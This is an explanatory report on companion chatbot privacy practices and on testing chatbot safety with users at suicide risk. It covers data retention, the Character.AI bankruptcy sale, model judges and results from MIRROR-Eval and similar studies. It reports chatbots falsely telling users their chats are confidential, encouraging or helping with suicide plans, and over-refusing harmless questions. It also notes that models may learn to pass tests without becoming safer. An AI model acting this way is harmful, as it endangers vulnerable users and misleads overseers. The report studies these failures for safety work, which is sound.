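People who don't use the product also need a way to complain. Fernando had no account whose settings he could change. Petrini told *El País*, the newspaper that first reported the case, that Fernando could use his rights under Europe's data protection law to ask Google and OpenAI to remove the number. An operator can act on such a request the same day by adding the number to the output filter's blocklist, though the model may still contain it.

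That list contains private phone numbers, so the operator should not store it as plain text. It can store a scrambled version of each number, known as a hash, and check replies by hashing any numbers in them and looking for matches. An ordinary hash would give little protection, because a computer can hash all 100 million possible numbers in seconds and see which ones match. The operator therefore has to hash the numbers with a secret key and store the key separately from the list.

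## Storing, reviewing and sharing users' conversations

A companion chatbot's operator usually keeps a copy of the conversation, even if the chatbot never repeats a private detail to anyone else. Suppose the user in the knight story says they no longer want to be alive, sees a crisis referral and closes the app. The operator now has a transcript, and probably an alert from its detector. Its policy has to specify who can read them, what else the company may do with them, and when it deletes them.

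### Storage and staff access

A companion chatbot has to store some data to remember its users, but it doesn't need every conversation. Character.AI keeps every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). Operators have to decide how long to keep chats, especially after a user stops coming back. Character.AI's bankruptcy sale originally covered more than 21 million US accounts, according to Hong's *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026), but the service has only about 12 million monthly users worldwide. If each of those users has one account, at least 9 million US accounts go unused in a typical month. Their owners gain nothing from the stored chats but would still be harmed if the chats leaked.

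The operator also has to decide which staff may read chats and why. Noé Campo built the companion service Seewa AI alone in three weeks and had nearly 400 users when he spoke to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism. He told users on his site that all conversations were encrypted and stayed between them and their companion. But Campo could open every conversation and uploaded photo, and he read chats to understand his users' psychology. He told the reporter that he needed to encrypt everything as soon as possible.

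Encryption can stop outsiders from reading messages on their way to the server, and it can protect stored files from a thief who lacks the key. But the model normally needs the plain text to write a reply, so an operator that runs the model can usually read the chat too. Encryption therefore protects users less than they might assume, and an honest notice would state who holds the key.

Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a role-play app from Romania, told the Bureau that he and his wife read the content their system flags. That is easier to defend than Campo's browsing, because somebody has to check alerts. A workable rule lets staff and contractors open a chat only for a recorded reason, such as an alert, a user's report or a court order, and requires software to log each access. If the owner works alone, nobody else can check the log, so he should tell users plainly that he can read what they write.

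### Training, vendors and deletion

*The Governance of Intimacy* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the privacy policies and terms of service of six romantic AI platforms, three Western and three Chinese. All six reserve the right to train on users' content, and three offer no way to refuse.

| Platform | How a user can refuse training | Other terms on users' content |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's companion, Ani | A switch in the settings | A licence to share content for "any purpose", which conflicts with the privacy policy |
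| Nomi | None | Immediate deletion on request, but content may form part of a sale of the service |
| Replika | None | A perpetual, irrevocable licence |
| Maoxiang | A switch or a request | Some logs kept because Chinese law requires it |
| Zhumengdao | A request to the company | Some logs kept because Chinese law requires it |
| Xingye | None | A licence combined with strict liability terms for users |

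Zhan and colleagues argue that the perpetual licences defeat the purpose of the opt-outs. That seems too strong, since a company that honours an opt-out will leave the user's later chats out of training. But an opt-out cannot remove what a model has already learned, and a broad licence gives the company an argument if it later decides not to honour the opt-out. The comparison covers only what companies wrote, so it can't show whether Nomi really deletes chats immediately, or how often Replika's staff use the access that its policy allows.

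The safer default is to train on users' chats only if they agree when asked separately from the terms of service. Probably few users would agree, and those who did might differ from the rest, so the operator would have less material and a less representative sample. Australia's regulator found that three of the four companion companies it questioned trained on users' chats, which suggests that the industry values them highly.

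Sharing with vendors needs a separate decision because a chat can pass through several other companies, which may host the model, store files, send emails or sell advertising. Nomi's policy refers only to sharing for "core functionality" and names no recipients. Replika and Maoxiang list marketing among their uses of data, while Grok's policy rules it out. None of the six explains in detail what triggers sharing or what technical limits apply to recipients.

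Campo's service emailed absent users messages based on their last conversation, such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" Emails like this can easily expose chat content through an ordinary vendor, and they put part of a private chat in an inbox that an employer or partner may be able to read. Operators can avoid this by sending a notice with no chat content. They should also forbid vendors from using chats for their own purposes and keep risk alerts out of advertising systems.

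Deletion is the hardest promise to keep because chats are copied to many places. When a user deletes a chat, the operator must also remove it from backups, vendors' systems, the companion's memory notes and any file that a reviewer saved. The operator can encrypt each user's chats with a separate key and destroy that key, which makes the copies in old backups unreadable. This does not affect a model that has already been trained on the chat. A policy should therefore state how long each kind of copy is kept, and should not promise that a chat has been completely deleted if the company has trained a model on it.

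### Italy's case against Replika

In Europe an operator must also have a legal basis for each use of a chat, such as the user's consent or the need to provide the service. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, enforced this rule against Luka, the company behind Replika. In February 2023 it ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people.

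In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million. It found that at the time of the order the company had not identified a legal basis for its processing, and that its privacy policy was inadequate. Luka also had no age check, although it claimed to exclude minors. The Garante found shortcomings in the checks Luka added later, and opened a separate inquiry into how the company trained its model.

The finding on legal basis affects other operators most. Storing a chat so that the companion can continue it later is part of the service the user asked for. Training a future model on the same chat is much harder to justify as part of that service, as Scatter Lab found in South Korea when it relied on a vague clause about new services. An operator should therefore identify the legal basis for every use of a chat and drop any use that lacks one.

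### The Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat exposure

In 2025 researchers at Cybernews, a security news site, found a server that exposed more than 43 million messages from over 400,000 users of two companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat. The apps' developer, a Hong Kong company, had not put a password or any other access control on the server, so anyone who knew its address could access the messages. A routine check for publicly accessible servers would probably have caught the mistake.

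The exposed data contained no names or email addresses, but it did contain IP addresses, which identify an internet connection, and device identifiers, which distinguish one phone from another. An internet provider can usually link an IP address and a time to a customer, and a criminal with data from another leak might match a device identifier to an email address. The messages may also identify their writers. Sydney Saubestre, an analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, said of Character.AI's chats that details in long conversations can identify people even after a company removes their names (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*).

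An operator can make a leak much less harmful by storing messages under a random code, keeping IP addresses in a separate system and deleting those addresses after a few days. The length of storage matters just as much. If a service with steady traffic keeps chats for 30 days instead of two years, a leak of its whole archive exposes about 4% as many messages.

The policy also has to specify who tells users about a breach, and how fast. Users need to know whether the leak included messages and photos, because someone may use them for blackmail. The notice requires care, since an email that names a romance app may reveal its use to anyone who shares the inbox.

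### The sale of Character.AI

A company that fails can sell its users' chats to repay its creditors. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and asked to sell nearly all its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In November it chose an opening bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company that had existed for one day. The judge approved the opening bidder on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind it, and Character.AI named the investment firm Octave Advisors, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026).

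Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's bankruptcy auction with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). It would get the app, the brand, the AI models and the user data. Disney won a separate $20 million licence that covers some of the technology but not the app or the chat histories.

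The court had not approved either sale by 5 December 2026. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* gives 7 and 8 December as the hearing dates and about 31 December as the completion date.

Much of the legal argument concerns what Character.AI had promised its users. If, on the day a company files for bankruptcy, its privacy policy prohibits the transfer of personal data, US law allows the company to sell the data only in a way that fits the policy, or with the court's approval after an independent privacy ombudsman has had a chance to report. Character.AI's policy allowed transfers in a sale of the company. But the company had updated the policy on 1 July, while it was looking for a buyer, and the Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous". The office asked for a record of earlier versions and of how the company told users about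 the changes, Smalley reports.

Users may also have relied on what the characters told them. *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) reports that all five characters in the Consumer Federation of America's test of therapist bots called the conversation confidential. One promised that anything the user shared "stays just between you and me". A character's words may not count legally as the company's privacy policy, but most users will see the promise and never open the policy. Operators should train their chatbots to answer privacy questions accurately and test that they do, or have ordinary code supply the answers.

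The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. They argued that state law bars the company from selling users' personal information, particularly sensitive chats and chats that users wrote as minors. Hong reports that the opening bidder's contract neither required the bidder to keep existing privacy protections nor restricted how it could use the data or who could receive it. According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, the company's draft sale contract contained none of the nine conditions for users' data that a coalition of 39 states and the District of Columbia had set earlier.

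The Oregon Department of Justice went further, warning in its announcement, Duncan (2026), *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, that a buyer would have no obligation to honour requests to delete data. The draft contract probably imposes no such obligation, but California's general privacy law, for example, would still give residents a right to deletion. Saubestre also thought the old privacy policy would bind the buyer until users agreed to a change. The states' case is stronger on enforcement, because a duty written into the court's order is easier to enforce than one inferred from an ambiguous policy.

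Character.AI answers that this is not a sale to a data broker, and that user data has to move with the platform so that people can keep their characters and chat histories. This is a serious argument for active users, some of whom would grieve if they lost their history with a companion, but a weak one for the millions of idle accounts. The company could ask the owners of those accounts whether they want to move, and delete the chats of those who don't reply.

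After the states' challenge, the company also excluded the accounts of users under 18 and the data associated with them. This concession leaves two gaps. A 15-year-old who gave a false year of birth is recorded as an adult. Someone who used the service at 16 and has since turned 18 may have an adult account containing chats written as a child. The states' objection covers those chats, but the company's announcement refers only to accounts of users under 18.

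Excluding the chats from the sale also doesn't remove them from the models being sold. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, wants the court to pause until it knows how the company built those models. He cites Federal Trade Commission orders that made companies destroy models built on improperly obtained data, including a 2022 order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that collected data from children under 13. Those orders ended cases about unlawful collection, and nobody has yet proved such a violation against Character.AI. But the company told its proposed buyer that it had records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied, so the court should be able to find out how the models were built without a long delay.

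The court has ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman, Lucy Thomson, to advise it on the sale. Sales of smaller services may get no such scrutiny. Minh Luong sold OpenCharacter, which by his count has 100,000 users, to a buyer that neither side has named. He had read many of the users' chats. A policy written before anyone wants to sell could promise that a buyer must accept the same terms, that users will get at least 30 days to delete their chats before the sale, and that safety records will never transfer.

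### Detection creates a health record

The promise about safety records matters because the data in Character.AI's sale included internal risk scores for users the company had flagged, according to Hong. The available reports don't explain what the scores measured. If any concerned suicide or self-harm, they would be some of the most sensitive data in the sale, and they would have come from a system meant to protect users.

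Such scores can also be wrong about most of the people they describe. If the operator in the earlier worked example permanently attached each alert to the user's account, nearly nine in ten of the labels would be false, and a later owner could not tell which ones were false.

Hanson describes how some laws require chatbot operators to infer something about a user's mental health, while others restrict what operators can do with that inference. Oregon's chatbot law requires operators to detect "intent" to self-harm, which they may have to infer from indirect signals. Laws such as Washington's My Health My Data Act treat such inferences as protected health data.

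The conflict is less severe for detection than for storage. A classifier can check a message and keep no result if it finds nothing, and a positive result only has to be kept until the chatbot responds. Once deleted, the result cannot leak or be transferred. But Washington's act counts inferring health data as collecting it, so the operator still needs the user's consent or an argument that the processing is necessary for the service.

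Improving the detector is harder to reconcile with privacy because developers need real conversations, and Hanson points out that removing identifying details can make them useless for training. One standard method for US medical records removes 18 kinds of identifier, including most dates. If a user writes that they won't be here for their son's birthday on 4 May, removing the date hides how soon that is. Keeping such details makes the text more useful but easier to trace to its writer. Some states also let people withdraw consent, and if users with suicidal thoughts withdraw more often than others, the training data will underrepresent the people the detector is meant to identify.

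An operator could ask a small group of adult users for separate, revocable permission to study their chats. Ash's makers examined real conversations with consent in this way. The sample would over-represent people who are comfortable sharing, but that is a smaller problem than building a large archive of distressed users' chats without asking them.

### A record that serves both purposes

SB 243's annual report requires only a count of referrals, so the operator doesn't need to know whether two referrals went to the same person. Ordinary code can add one to a counter whenever it displays a referral.

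The operator needs a link to an account to review alerts and follow up with users, so it should store that link separately and only for a short time. The retention periods below are suggestions, and a lawyer should check them against each state's law.

| Record | Fields | Kept for | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral counter | Year and number of referrals | Three years after the report | Compliance staff, with the total published |
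| Safety case | Random case number, date, risk level, detector version, response, reviewer's decision | 90 days | Safety team |
| Account link | Case number and account | 30 days | Reviewer on duty |
| Chat extract | Flagged message and the messages needed to understand it | Until the review ends, and at most 30 days | Assigned reviewer |
| Quality totals | Monthly alerts, confirmed alerts and confirmed misses | Indefinitely | Anyone |

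When the knight's user discloses a wish to be dead, the app shows a referral, adds one to the counter and opens a safety case at level 1. It saves no chat extract if the sample rules for that level don't require staff review. The account link lets the companion check on the user over the next few days. The operator deletes the link after 30 days, and only the totals remain after 90 days.

The record leaves out names, IP addresses, device identifiers, diagnoses and any running score. It can't be used for advertising or training because neither system has access to it. If a user asks for deletion, the company should remove the link and the extract at once, unless staff are dealing with an emergency. The counter does not need to change because it doesn't identify who received the referral.

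Monthly totals can still help someone identify a user on a very small service. If a companion with 40 users published one confirmed case in a month, a friend who knew that the user had been unwell might guess who it was. An operator that small should publish only annual figures, or combine the small numbers.

The main drawback of deleting the link is that after a month the operator no longer knows what a user disclosed, even if it was a past suicide attempt. It would be better to ask users whether the companion may keep a note of the disclosure. They could then see, correct and delete the note, which they cannot do with a hidden score. Some people at risk will refuse, and the companion will have to ask again if they mention distress later.

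### What privacy measures cost in safety monitoring

An operator can reduce its archive further by storing chat histories only on users' phones. The app sends the recent conversation to the server with each new message, and the server deletes it after replying. The input filter, the model and the output filter still receive everything they need, so the protocol can work almost as before. However, the operator can no longer sample old conversations for cases its detector missed. Users who lose their phones may also lose the companion's memory, and anyone who can unlock a user's phone may be able to read the chats.

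Running the model itself on the phone gives much stronger privacy, because no message has to leave the device, but it also weakens safety the most. The phone can run a classifier and display a crisis line, but staff cannot review an alert unless the app sends it to them. A user could also decline updates and keep an old classifier for years. This design would be more suitable for adults who understand those limits than for teenagers.

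Encrypting stored chats with a key that only the user holds is a middle option. Staff, thieves and new owners can't read old chats. The model can process a chat only while the user has it open, so the detector can act during a conversation, but nobody can search the archive afterwards. For alerts at the highest levels, the app could send staff an extract before it locks the rest, if the operator has told users about this beforehand.

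Deleting chats after a short period can destroy evidence. Sewell Setzer's mother sued Character.AI eight months after his death. If the company had deleted all chats after 30 days and the family had no copy, she would have found it much harder to show what the chatbot had written to him. An operator that expects lawsuits might prefer short retention for that reason.

A policy can guard against this by pausing deletion when the operator learns of a death, a serious injury or a legal claim, and by letting users download their chats at any time. Families will not always know about the account within 30 days, but a copy on the user's own device would still be there after the operator deletes its own. Such a copy would also not add to the operator's archive, which a thief could steal or a buyer could acquire.

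## Testing whether the rules work

An operator that has written rules on self-harm, dangerous content and personal data still needs to test whether its chatbot follows them. It needs to run long conversations between simulated users and the finished product, score the replies against written criteria, have people check the scores, and repeat the tests after every update.

### The finished product

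A model can answer very differently depending on whether a tester reaches it through the app that users open or through an API, which lets other software send text straight to the model. For *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five general models 30 questions about suicide, 100 times by each route. On questions that clinicians had rated very risky to answer, the models gave direct answers in 24.8% of trials through the API and 4.6% through the companies' own websites. For the next level of risk, the figures were 80.1% and 48.4%.

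Companies that develop models can add instructions and filters to their own chatbots that the model alone lacks. A companion company that uses the model through an API has none of these unless it builds its own, so it can't rely on the safety record of the developer's chatbot, even though both use the same model.

VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots handle suicide risk, works only through the API. It does not cover pop-ups or handovers to human staff, and every conversation starts without memory (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026, *VERA-MH*). This is fine for a company choosing between models. A companion operator also has to test with the character, system prompt, memory and filters switched on. The operator should use adult and child accounts, and include the messages the companion sends unprompted.

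### Simulated users and long conversations

Nobody can ethically send people in crisis to an untested chatbot, so most testers have a language model play the user. VERA-MH uses 100 personas, written descriptions of a user's age, circumstances and state of mind. Thirty each are at high, medium and low risk of suicide, and 10 are at no risk. In early versions, the simulated users wrote messages of several tidy paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely. The developers changed the instructions so that they would write more like real people and end the conversation if the chatbot stopped being useful.

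The simulation is still imperfect. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians to rate 90 conversations from an earlier version of it. The clinicians typically rated the users' problems "mostly realistic" and their writing style "somewhat realistic". How openly a user disclosed suicidal thoughts matched the developers' instructions in only 36.5% of ratings. Guarded users are the hardest to detect, and testers can't be sure a test includes as many of them as intended.

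Several methods improve on this. Juneja and Lomidze had software check each simulated message against the persona before sending it to Replika. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, adjusted its simulated users to match anonymised patterns of real use from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). At the company Mpathic, trained psychologists play the users, which is slower but probably more lifelike. Mpathic found that almost all the models struggled with subtler signs of risk and tended to give worse advice in long conversations, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). AI companies pay Mpathic to improve their models, so it has an interest in finding problems. A companion operator should add personas who talk about their own distress through a character, since a test built for assistants may not include any.

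Most tests are also much shorter than real companion chats. Belli and colleagues recommend a maximum of 30 messages, which would take half an hour at one message a minute. Character.AI's users average two hours a day. An operator can't run every test for two hours, but it can run some that long and spread others over several days to see how the companion uses its memory.

### Written criteria and checks on the judge

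Reviewers often disagree when asked only whether a reply was "appropriate". VERA-MH's criteria cover five areas: noticing possible risk, asking about it, guiding the user to human help, holding a supportive conversation, and being honest about the limits of AI. A model judge (a language model that scores another model's answers) works through up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no. In each area, it checks for the most serious failure first and stops at the first failure it finds. Belli and colleagues report that this format made both clinicians and model judges more consistent. The format also shows the developer exactly what to fix.

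The criteria should score help and harm separately. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations and found that newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly. But Axios reports that the same reply may contain both advice to seek support and the suicide-related story or farewell note the user asked for. A test that passes any reply mentioning a hotline would miss the harm in such a reply.

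A model judge can score thousands of conversations quickly, but people have to check its ratings. Bentley and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clinicians scored 0.77 with one another, and four model judges scored between 0.77 and 0.82 against the clinicians' majority view. Agreement was good overall, but the judges gave the worst rating to only 77% to 85% of the cases that the clinicians' majority had rated worst. If a judge finds 80% of the harmful conversations and raises no false alarms, a measured failure rate of 8% means a true rate of 10%.

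The clinicians also disagreed with each other at times, most often with one choosing "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm". An operator therefore needs several clinicians to read each conversation in the sample used to check the judge. Bentley and colleagues also advise against letting a model judge itself or another model from the same family, and suggest combining several judges.

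Operators should rerun the test whenever they change the model, the system prompt, a filter or the memory. A newer model can do worse than the one it replaces, as the audit of refused referrals showed. Hiding some test cases from the developers who train the model also helps. Otherwise the model may learn to pass the test without becoming safer with real users.

### A test set for the three policy areas

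The test set needs cases where a safeguard should act and harmless cases where it should not. These examples follow the rules suggested in earlier sections.

| Policy area | A safeguard should act | The chat should continue normally |
|---|---|---|
| Users at risk | Each Columbia level, stated plainly and only hinted at; distress voiced through a character; a user who declines a referral and changes the subject | A death in a tragedy; grief for a parent; a student's question about suicide statistics |
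| Dangerous content | A request for usable detail inside a crime story; a user who wants praise for extreme dieting; a stated wish to hurt a colleague | The guilty nurse's thoughts; the signs that a friend who took a drug needs an ambulance |
| Personal details | A request for an ex's new address; a phone number planted in another test account; a classmate's number in a character's description | A crisis line's number; a dentist's office; a number the user typed a minute ago |

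The knight message fits in neither column, because the right response is to ask what the user meant. The tester should write down the expected response to every case before running the test, or they may be tempted to accept whatever the chatbot did.

The right-hand column helps identify chatbots that refuse too much. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a 2025 study in which Gemini would not say how many people die by suicide in the United States each year, and ChatGPT declined to name online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts.

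For test cases involving personal details, testers should invent the people and plant a phone number that the operator owns, so that a failure exposes nobody. Numbers reserved for fiction are a poor choice because an output filter may reasonably be designed to let them through.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a chatbot fails in 1% of conversations of a certain kind. The chance that it passes 300 independent trials in a row is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is no higher than about 1%, but can't rule out 0.5%. In the earlier example of a service with 1,500 at-risk conversations in every million, a 1% failure rate would still mean 15 failures. When no trial fails, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate, so lowering that limit to 0.1%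 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

The same uncertainty applies when a test finds some failures. Twelve failures in 120 trials is a 10% failure rate, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 6% and 17%. This makes it hard to tell whether an update has helped. If an update cut failures from 10% to 5%, a test with 120 trials of each version would have only about a 30% chance of showing a statistically significant improvement. To have an 80% chance, the operator would need about 430 trials of each version.

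Tests also need many harmless conversations. Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations with each of their 100 personas, so only 20 conversations involve a user with no risk. If the chatbot overreacts in none of the 20, its true rate of overreaction could still be 14%. As the calculation on alerts showed, a detector's usefulness can depend on whether it wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations or 0.1%, and 20 conversations are too few to measure that difference.

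These calculations assume that the trials are independent, but repeated trials of the same question are not. Stamatis and colleagues put six very high-risk questions to GPT-5.1, 100 times each, and it answered directly 13.67% of the time. One question accounted for 81 of the 82 direct answers, and the other five drew only one in 500 trials, so the average describes none of the six well. Repeating a question measures how consistently a model responds to it, but testing how the model treats other users requires new cases.

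### MIRROR-Eval

MIRROR-Eval, the October 2026 evaluation that supplied the earlier figures on therapist characters, tested companions and general assistants under the same conditions. Researchers at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, and FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, ran it. The paper, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, describes 960 conversations of 20 turns each, held through the interfaces the public uses.

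The test covered eight product configurations. Three were Character.AI characters (a bully, a best friend and a therapist), and the others were Replika, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The six simulated users were a girl of 13, a boy of 17, a man of 19, a woman of 26, a man of 42 and a widow of 68. The researchers simulated each user at two stages, passive thoughts of suicide ("ideation") and an explicit plan ("planning"). They kept ten conversations for each combination of configuration, user and stage, or 120 per configuration.

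GPT-5.4 labelled each reply for nine harmful behaviours and seven protective ones. The harmful ones include shaming the user, agreeing that their situation is hopeless, discouraging professional help and giving instructions. Kind words elsewhere in the conversation did not cancel a harmful label. The table gives the share of conversations with at least five harmful labels. The last column applies the arithmetic above to 120 trials.

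| Configuration | Five or more harmful labels | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% | 86–96% |
| Character.AI, bully | 86.7% | 79–92% |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% | 78–90% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 75–88% |
| Replika | 76.7% | 68–83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 28–45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 11–24% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 6–17% |

The ranges for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 overlap, so the test doesn't show which is safer. The gap between those two and the companion chatbots is far too wide to be due to chance.

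The difference in crisis referrals was just as large. At the ideation stage, 5.4% of conversations with companions included a referral, compared with 82.9% of those with general assistants. At the planning stage, the figures rose to 17.9% and 96.7%. The judge read transcripts, so the companions' figures could be too low if an app displayed a crisis banner outside the chat. The companions often listened without judging, about 60% as often as the assistants at the ideation stage, so a user might well feel understood without learning where to get help.

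A chatbot should become more careful when a user moves from ideation to a clear plan, and GPT-5.5 did. Its share of conversations with five or more harmful labels fell from 23.3% to 10.0%, but Grok's rose from 65.0% to 100%. Replika's average number of harmful labels per conversation tripled from 6.0 to 18.0, and the best friend's doubled from 10.6 to 21.2. The researchers caution that the judge may react more strongly to explicit content, or that the simulated users may have behaved differently at this stage.

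Counting labels also hides which kinds of harmful behaviour occurred. Grok and Replika look similar in the table, but about two-thirds of Grok's harmful labels at the planning stage were for replacing professional help or human relationships. The three arguably worst behaviours (glorifying suicide, helping with a plan and giving instructions) averaged 1.3 labels per conversation for Grok, and between 3.7 and 6.2 for the four companion configurations. An operator that adapts this test should report those three separately.

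### How far to trust MIRROR-Eval

The judge, GPT-5.4, is the weakest part of the study. It comes from the same family as GPT-5.5, one of the products it scored, and no second model checked its labels. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the behaviours, but not the judge's labels. Only four accepted the definition of "substituting professional care", which became the companions' most common harmful label at the planning stage. The researchers updated the criteria after the experts' feedback.

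The main result probably still holds. Without that contested label, the companions averaged about 13 harmful labels per planning conversation, compared with about 4 for the assistants.

The simulated users also limit what the test can show. A fairly small language model played all six, and it kept talking for 20 turns whatever the chatbot said. A real person might have closed the app after two messages from the bully, or might have grown attached over months, which no 20-turn test can reproduce. The test was set in Singapore, and the personas' speech drew on the country's four official languages and Singlish, its colloquial English. Chatbots trained mainly on American and European text may miss a hint in Singlish that they would catch in American English, so the rates could differ elsewhere.

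The companion group's four configurations also come from only two products, and three of them are characters that ran on the same Character.AI model. The results describe those characters between May and July 2026 and can't be extended to Nomi or Chai.

The paper is inconsistent about whether it helps for a chatbot to recognise that a user is at risk. It concludes that recognition and safer responses "moved together" among general assistants, but it reports a correlation of only -0.165 between recognition and harmful replies, where -1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 would be none. The evidence better supports a weak relationship. Grok usually recognised the crisis and still did badly, so an operator that measured only recognition would have rated it well.

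### The studies of 25 chatbots and 29 apps

The study with simulated adolescents mentioned earlier, *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025), examined written policies as well as behaviour. It found a self-harm policy for all 10 general assistants but only 7 of 15 companions (46.7%). One researcher then held three conversations with each chatbot, about suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians scored the 75 transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

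The assistants referred the user to a specific resource in 73.3% of conversations and the companions in 11.1%. The study can't show whether having a policy makes a chatbot safer. Every assistant had a policy, so there were no assistants without one to compare them with, and companies that write a policy may also spend more on training and filters. Each chatbot had only one conversation for each emergency, so the results are much more informative about the two groups than about any single product.

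*Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation*, a 2025 study by Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski, tested 29 chatbots with a fixed series of messages that were based on the Columbia scale and expressed rising risk. None of the 29 met the original criteria for an adequate response. Under relaxed criteria, 15 were marginal and 14 inadequate, often because they couldn't provide emergency contact information. According to Scienceline, 24 of the 29 were mental health chatbots and five were general-purpose models. Products sold for mental health should arguably meet a higher standard than companions, but the study didn't test companions, so it doesn't show how they would perform.

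### Why the results differ

The audit of refused referrals, by contrast, found a referral in nearly every first reply. This is compatible with the finding by Pichowicz and colleagues that no chatbot did an adequate job, because the audit tested newer general models and counted any recommendation of outside help, while Pichowicz and colleagues required more than that.

Researchers also disagree about what a good response is. According to Science in Poland, Pichowicz thinks a chatbot should say plainly that it cannot help and that the user should seek professional help immediately. Saltz and Leibowicz describe criteria from four mental health professionals that count an invitation to keep talking as a safe behaviour, so a chatbot that followed Pichowicz's advice exactly would lose marks under them.

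Test results also depend on the simulated user. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* reports that in tests by Common Sense Media and others, chatbots had improved markedly at responding to direct statements of suicidal intent from simulated teenagers, and most offered crisis resources. It also cites a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate with a fictional 13-year-old, in which 44% of responses were harmful. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* describes another study, which ran 810 simulated conversations with nine chatbots. It found the most concerning behaviour with users who had psychosis or mania, and the least with users who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. An average over all users therefore depends on how many of each kind the researchers included.

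Failure rates can also be much higher in tests than in real use. On 30 published questions about suicide, the mental health chatbot Ash answered directly 11.27% of the time. In 20,000 real conversations, Stamatis and colleagues found three (0.015%) in which a user mentioned self-injury and neither the model nor the classifier offered crisis resources. Every test question was about suicide, unlike most of the real conversations, and the test left out Ash's classifier. Also, a direct answer to a low-risk question isn't necessarily a failure.

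Neither figure can replace the other. The 0.015% is a minimum, because clinicians read only the conversations that the study's model judge had flagged. Even a perfect result in real use might only mean that the hardest cases hadn't come up yet. Stamatis and colleagues argue for continuous checks on real conversations instead of a one-off certificate. Their argument is sound, but an operator still needs the test before release, when there are no real conversations to check.

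### Figures to ask an operator for

A journalist, regulator or parent who wants to know whether a companion is safe should ask for more than the number of referrals it gave. These figures would reveal much more:

- the number of test conversations, simulated users and turns, with the product version and the date
- the share of test conversations at each risk level in which the user received a referral, with passive ideation listed separately
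- the same share after the user declined help once
- the rate of replies that encouraged harm or gave usable dangerous detail, by subject
- the number of private phone numbers and addresses per million replies, and any that crossed from one account to another
- the share of harmless conversations that a safeguard interrupted
- the live detector's precision and recall, measured against clinicians' labels
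- the share of harmful replies that the model judge missed when clinicians checked it
- the results before and after the latest update, and whether a failed test has ever delayed a release

Every rate should come with the number of trials behind it, because "no failures" means little if the operator ran only 20 conversations. A single overall score can also hide very poor results in one area. In an earlier test, Replika did very well on suicide and very badly on eating, which would average out to a mediocre score.

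Few operators publish anything like this, although the red-teaming that companion companies described to Australia's regulator suggests some could supply part of it. Outsiders will also struggle to check the answers. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots and delusional beliefs, notes that independent evaluators have to take the AI companies' few public reports on usage at face value. Participants at the workshop for which Saltz and Leibowicz wrote their primer broadly agreed that it isn't enough for companies to measure themselves against their own criteria. They wanted shared tests and a trusted third party that could hold sensitive conversations for researchers.

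In the meantime, outsiders can run some tests. VERA-MH's code is public, verified researchers can request MIRROR-Eval's conversations, and Transluce plans to release its tools by the end of 2026. A regulator could also require operators to provide test accounts with every filter switched on, including accounts registered to children. The regulator should choose the test cases itself and run them without warning, so that the operator can't prepare a special version of the chatbot for them.
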